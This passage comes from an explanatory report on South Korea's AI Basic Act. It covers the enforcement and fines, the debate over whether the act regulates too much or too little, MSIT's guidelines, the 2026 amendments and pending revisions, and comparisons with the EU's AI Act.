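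Public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have undergone an assessment, so the incentive to complete one is commercial. A developer that hoped to sell its hiring tool to ministries would have much more reason to do so than one that sold only to private employers.

### Foreign companies

The act also reaches conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users. Every foreign operator within its scope has the same basic duties, but Article 36 requires only some of them to appoint a domestic agent. A company without an address or office in the country needs one if it meets any of these conditions, which the US International Trade Administration sets out:

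- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year
- a past fine for disobeying an MSIT order to stop or correct a breach

The agent submits safety results under Article 32, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the company's work on the Article 34 measures. OpenAI and Google meet the criteria, according to the news site New Kerala. A small American seller of hiring software would probably not need an agent, though it would still have to give notice and label the letters.

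### From breach to fine

Only three failures lead to an administrative fine, which can reach 30 million won (roughly $21,000). Shin & Kim list them as giving no advance notice, failing to appoint a required domestic agent, and disobeying an MSIT order to stop or correct a breach.

Most other breaches must go through several steps before a fine is possible. MSIT can open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40 if it finds or suspects a breach, or if it receives a report or complaint. If it confirms the breach, it can order the operator to stop the conduct or put it right. The operator faces a fine only if it disobeys. For the developer of the hiring tool, the consequences would be:

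| The developer fails to | Consequence |
|---|---|
| tell the employer in advance that the tool uses AI | A fine, with no need for an order first |
| label the rejection letters | An investigation and an order, then a fine if the developer disobeys |
| take the Article 34 measures | An investigation and an order, then a fine if the developer disobeys |
| check whether the tool is high-impact | No separate penalty, but the Article 34 duties still apply |
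| assess the effects on applicants' rights | No order and no fine |

The safety duty for very large systems is enforced in the same way as the labelling duty. An AI company that neglected it would first face an investigation and an order. If it disobeyed the order, it could be fined up to 30 million won, the same maximum that a small software firm could face for omitting a notice from its contract. MSIT is holding back fines for at least the act's first year.

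An order to suspend a service is probably a greater threat than the fine. A large company could easily afford 30 million won, but it could lose far more in sales during a suspension. The threat depends on whether MSIT is willing to investigate and issue such orders.

Article 42, the act's separate penalty clause, seems to have little to do with these requirements. Park groups it with the provisions on public institutions, not the rules for operators. It most likely applies to people who serve on the act's official bodies, such as a committee member who leaks confidential information.

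Maximum fines under the EU's AI Act range, depending on the breach, from €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7%. Even the lowest of these euro amounts is several hundred times the maximum fine under South Korea's act.

A rejected applicant could report the developer to MSIT, but probably has a better claim under privacy law. According to the law firm Hwawoo, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has, since 15 March 2024, let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations, or ask for an explanation of it. The claim is against whoever processes the personal data to make the decision, which here would normally be the employer. If a recruiter genuinely reviews each rejection, the decision is no longer fully automated and the applicant probably loses this right. The same review would probably also make the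 developer exempt from the high-impact duties, because MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI has a similar limit.

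## Does the act regulate too much or too little, and what has happened since it took effect?

Industry objected within a week of the vote. On 31 December 2024, the research arm of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, a trade body for online companies, published a paper called "Promotion Laws That Block Industry". Civic groups worried instead that the Assembly had passed a promotion law with a few weak safeguards.

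### The case that it regulates too much

The association complained mainly that companies could not tell whether the rules applied to them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. A startup has to guess early in development whether its system could have a "significant" effect on people, perhaps before it knows who will buy the product. The association also found no concrete standards for data quality or fairness.

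It also thought that MSIT could open an investigation too easily. A simple complaint is enough, which the association considered lax compared with other laws. In principle, a competitor could trigger an inspection of a company by filing a complaint. The risk depends on how often MSIT acts on complaints, which the act leaves largely to the ministry.

Some of the paper's other points are weaker. It listed certification and advance impact assessments among the burdens on companies, but under the act operators need only "endeavor" to assess impacts, and the certification provisions offer help. The association also called the act's technical and financial support insufficient. Since then, the government's AI budget has more than tripled, from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, but this funding is set in the annual budget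 and the act does not guarantee it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, praised the act's national strategy and much of its industrial policy in a September 2025 report. But it objected to combining strategy, promotion and regulation in one statute, because bad rules could undermine the rest.

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the compute threshold from Article 32 because the amount of computation used in training does not reliably predict risk. A small model can do serious harm if a hospital relies on it. Instead, ITIF wants the AI Safety Institute to test systems already on the market, monitor failures and publish its findings.

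Testing after release reveals a danger only once people are already exposed to it, whereas a developer knows how much computation it has used before it releases a model. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but it is an easy way to choose which models to examine early. The two approaches could also be combined. The threshold would determine which developers must manage risks before release, and the institute would check the results afterwards.

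ITIF argues against compulsory labels because watermarks are technically fragile, rules differ between countries, and labels give people a false sense of security without addressing disinformation or stolen work. It prefers voluntary standards for recording where a file came from, better public understanding of AI, and separate laws against particular harms. Its criticism is most persuasive for deliberate deception, since the act does not punish a user who removes a label, but a voluntary standard would not stop that user either. A compulsory label can still inform people who receive AI output from companies that follow the law.

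### The case that it regulates too little

Civic groups wanted an AI law quickly. Byoung-il Oh of Jinbonet, writing for APC, rejects the argument that regulation can wait because AI is at an early stage. Public institutions and businesses already use AI in recruitment, and Oh asks how a job seeker could recognise bias in such a system or complain about it. Police have reportedly developed and tested cameras meant to identify and track people and predict crime.

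The cameras are an example of why the lack of a ban matters to these groups. The act lists biometric analysis for criminal investigations as a high-impact field, so a company supplying such a system would probably have to manage risks and keep records. But the act doesn't ban any use of the cameras, and it might not apply at all to a use that counts as national security.

Oh also objects that the act covers too few high-impact operators, does not make developers of general-purpose AI disclose their training data, and sets inadequate penalties. The maximum fine is roughly $21,000. Song Tae-seop (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, cites an estimate that complying with the EU's high-risk rules costs €29,300 per system per year. If the Korean duties cost a similar amount, a company could save money by ignoring them until MSIT intervened. But the Korean duties are lighter,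 so they probably cost less, and the company would still risk a suspension order.

The strongest item on Oh's list is the lack of remedies. The act defines affected persons, which Oh welcomes, but gives them no rights of their own. This point has since gained support outside the civic groups. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said at a seminar on 16 November 2026 that the act deals inadequately with compensation and with how developers and operators should share liability. Jeong expected the problem to grow as AI agents carry out tasks in many quick steps, making it hard to establish which step went wrong. Jeong called for records that let investigators reconstruct an accident and for a discussion of how to connect the act to existing damages law and insurance, but also wanted the Assembly to assess the costs and benefits of any new rule before adopting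 it.

In its December 2025 opinion on the draft enforcement decree, the National Human Rights Commission asked for a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of MSIT's figure, and for limits on the exemption for defence and national security. The lower threshold would have covered more models and might have applied to Korean developers sooner.

### How MSIT answered

The final decree did not adopt the commission's threshold. The decree's two extra conditions for Article 32 brought the rule a little closer to ITIF's position, since computation alone no longer triggers the duty. The security exemption is in the act itself, so a decree could not have removed it but could have defined it narrowly.

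The act took effect on 22 January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year in response to companies' concerns. This was close to the grace period ITIF had requested. MSIT also issued guidelines and opened a support desk. It interpreted "high-impact" narrowly, so fewer companies have the heaviest duties, but the boundary is not much clearer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells AI services and so has an interest in lenient enforcement. It has cited this first year of guidance over punishment as a reference for other countries, according to Shim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*.

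Civic groups got less of what they wanted. MSIT told them in 2024 that penalties had to wait, which is also consistent with the decision to suspend fines. Anyone who thought the penalties too weak lost even those under the suspension.

### The amendments of 2026

The first amendment, Act No. 21311, took effect in two stages. The January stage appears to have dealt mainly with the presidential committee, which the government had expanded by decree in September 2025. Since the second stage took effect on 21 July, public bodies have had to consider AI products and services first when making purchases, and the act has provided for support to people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

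The July changes also created a procedure for confirming that a product or service counts as AI for public procurement. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, warns companies not to confuse this with asking MSIT whether a system is high-impact. A company could need both, the first to help it sell to the state and the second to find out its duties.

On 13 October, the Cabinet approved another amendment, due to take effect in April 2027. It will require those who produce AI training data in government projects to share it through AI Hub, a public data platform. They can refuse on grounds such as trade secrets, personal information, copyright or national security (Yeon Ji-an, 2026, *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과*). The amendment does little for the copyright holders who wanted to know what data private companies had used to train their AI.

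So far, the Assembly has mostly added to the act's provisions for promoting AI. The changes help companies that build or sell AI, but they do not address the complaints about the act's scope and remedies.

### Europe's delay

South Korea became the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to pass a comprehensive AI law. In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed its rules for standalone high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products now take effect in August 2028.

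South Korea was second to legislate, after the EU, but its duties for comparable uses took effect almost two years before the EU's will. In practice the lead is smaller, because MSIT has suspended fines and counts few systems as high-impact. The EU is also ahead in other areas. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026) reports that the EU's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 and that it gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models that month. People in the Korean industry told Lee and Nam that the EU rules would have limited extra effect in Korea, since companies there were already working under the AI Basic Act, but that exporters had to prepare.

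The EU's delay helps both sides of the Korean argument a little. Companies can ask why South Korea should go first when even the EU wants more time. Civic groups can reply that the Korean duties are much lighter and have been in force since January without obvious damage to the industry. Neither side can learn from the EU's experience with these rules until about 2028.

### What companies ask, and the problem with watermarks

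By September 2026, MSIT's support desk had received 461 online enquiries. Of these, 212 (46%) concerned transparency and 117 (25%) concerned high-impact status (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

Transparency probably drew the most enquiries because it affects the most companies. Any business that offers customers a chatbot has to think about notices and labels. MSIT has said that few uses qualify as high-impact AI, so many of the companies behind the 117 enquiries on that subject probably had no high-impact system and could not work that out from the act and the guideline. This supports the association's complaint of December 2024.

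The figures do not measure compliance, because a company that ignores the act has no reason to contact the desk, while a careful one may write several times. They also leave out affected persons, because the desk mainly serves businesses. Nobody can say whether 461 is a large number without knowing how many companies the act covers.

Companies often complain that MSIT requires a notice alongside an invisible watermark, a machine-readable label that people cannot see. They say the notice defeats the watermark's purpose, since adding the watermark is extra work if they have to show a notice anyway.

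The requirement has a reason, since ordinary viewers can't read a mark that only software can detect. But the same company may have to provide both kinds of mark. A developer can build a watermark into the way its model generates an image, while a small company that runs an app on someone else's model receives the finished image and may have no practical way to do this. One legal expert told Cho that the duty would work better if it fell on the model's developer.

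Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, who sponsored one of the original 19 bills, introduced an amendment along these lines in July. Developers would add a machine-readable mark, and companies offering services built on their models would add one that people can perceive. The Science and ICT Committee was still reviewing such a bill in September. The amendment would give each task to the company best able to do it, but people could still remove the marks, as ITIF pointed out.

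### The bank that provides no AI

At the November seminar where Jeong spoke, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a harder problem (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A bank might build its own AI to screen loan applications. Loan decisions are a listed high-impact use, but the bank could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally. If that argument held, the bank would be neither kind of AI business operator and would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them.

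This gap is wider than the one in the hiring example, where at least the seller of the tool has duties. When the bank builds the system itself, there is no seller, so possibly nobody has duties under the act. Applicants could still have rights under privacy law if the decision was fully automated, but as Kang pointed out, they need to know that AI was involved before they can challenge it.

Kang said that the act's wording leaves room for the bank's argument, but did not say that the argument was correct. A good argument against it is that a loan is a service, so a bank that relies on AI to decide who gets one is arguably using AI to provide that service. Lee Kwang-wook similarly holds that an employer does not become an operator merely because its staff summarise internal documents with AI, but that a system that decides on loans, or significantly influences the decision, needs closer examination.

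Kang found the same uncertainty about insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring. Having an employee make the final decision does not remove the uncertainty, because someone still has to judge how much the AI's score influenced that employee. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but are not high-impact.

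Even the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, does not seem to want the bank exempted. On 29 October, it submitted 19 proposed rule changes to MSIT. The first was to distinguish clearly between in-house AI and services for customers, but only for systems that are not high-impact, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). The act would therefore still cover the bank's loan screening, and a clause saying so might be one of the easier amendments to agree on.

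Several of the federation's other proposals would also clarify duties without simply removing them:

- If a company turns another firm's general-purpose AI into a high-impact service, it should manage the resulting risks itself.
- Developers of high-impact AI should have to give safety information to the companies using it, in place of publishing it on a website.
- "Generative AI" should cover only systems meant to create things such as text and images. The current definition could include software that produces a score or a probability.

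The federation says that much of the information is too sensitive to publish, so websites reveal little anyway. But under the second proposal, only business customers would receive it, so affected persons and the groups that speak for them would see even less.

### The revisions under way

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members introduced nine bills to amend the act. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes them, including these seven:

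| Lead sponsor | Party | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won | People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety |
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | Make operators set limits on what AI agents may do |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic Party | Make public bodies carry out security reviews before using AI |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive Party | Count AI that shapes job placement, work allocation and personnel management as high-impact |
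| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | Divide labelling between developers and service companies |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | Exempt minor edits, such as colour correction, from labelling |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic Party | State that companies may train AI on data that is not personal |

As in 2024, a politician's party does not reliably predict whether they want more regulation. Kim Sung-won's original bill included the principle "permit first, regulate later". Kim now wants state control over the most dangerous models, citing new security threats from powerful AI.

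The government prefers to add fewer duties. On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation (Kim Dong-won, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026). Under it, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify the rules for companies before adding to them. They should legislate quickly if misuse of AI poses a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot deal with. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the aim was rules that businesses could predict and that would reassure the public (ET News, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 2026).

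Members of the Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI since May 2024, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term, so there was a case for bringing some order to AI legislation. But the framework guides ministries and does not limit what members can propose.

Defence and national security are an exception to the preference for existing laws, because the committee wants the government to consider a separate act for them first. Yoo Sang-im told Kim Yong-min in December 2024 that such a law could follow "if necessary". Almost two years later the committee treats it as a priority, but their exemption from the AI Basic Act still applies.

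On 16 November, the government said it would improve the act to support innovation by companies. The minister now responsible is Bae Kyung-hoon, who argued for minimal standards at the Assembly's hearing in 2024.

MSIT is also rewriting its guideline on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that the act or a binding decree should define "significant" effect so that companies can predict how the law applies to them.

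The minimum one-year grace period on fines ends on 22 January 2027, and MSIT has not committed to imposing them then. At the end of October, it had not issued detailed rules on the duties for high-impact AI or on the safety of very large systems, although it had published drafts in March and July. If fines began in January, companies could be fined before the ministry had settled what it expected of them, so an extension seems quite possible.

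MSIT does not appear to have announced any investigation or order under the act. Most of the act's duties carry a fine only after an operator disobeys an order, so the end of the suspension will make little difference to them until the ministry starts to investigate.
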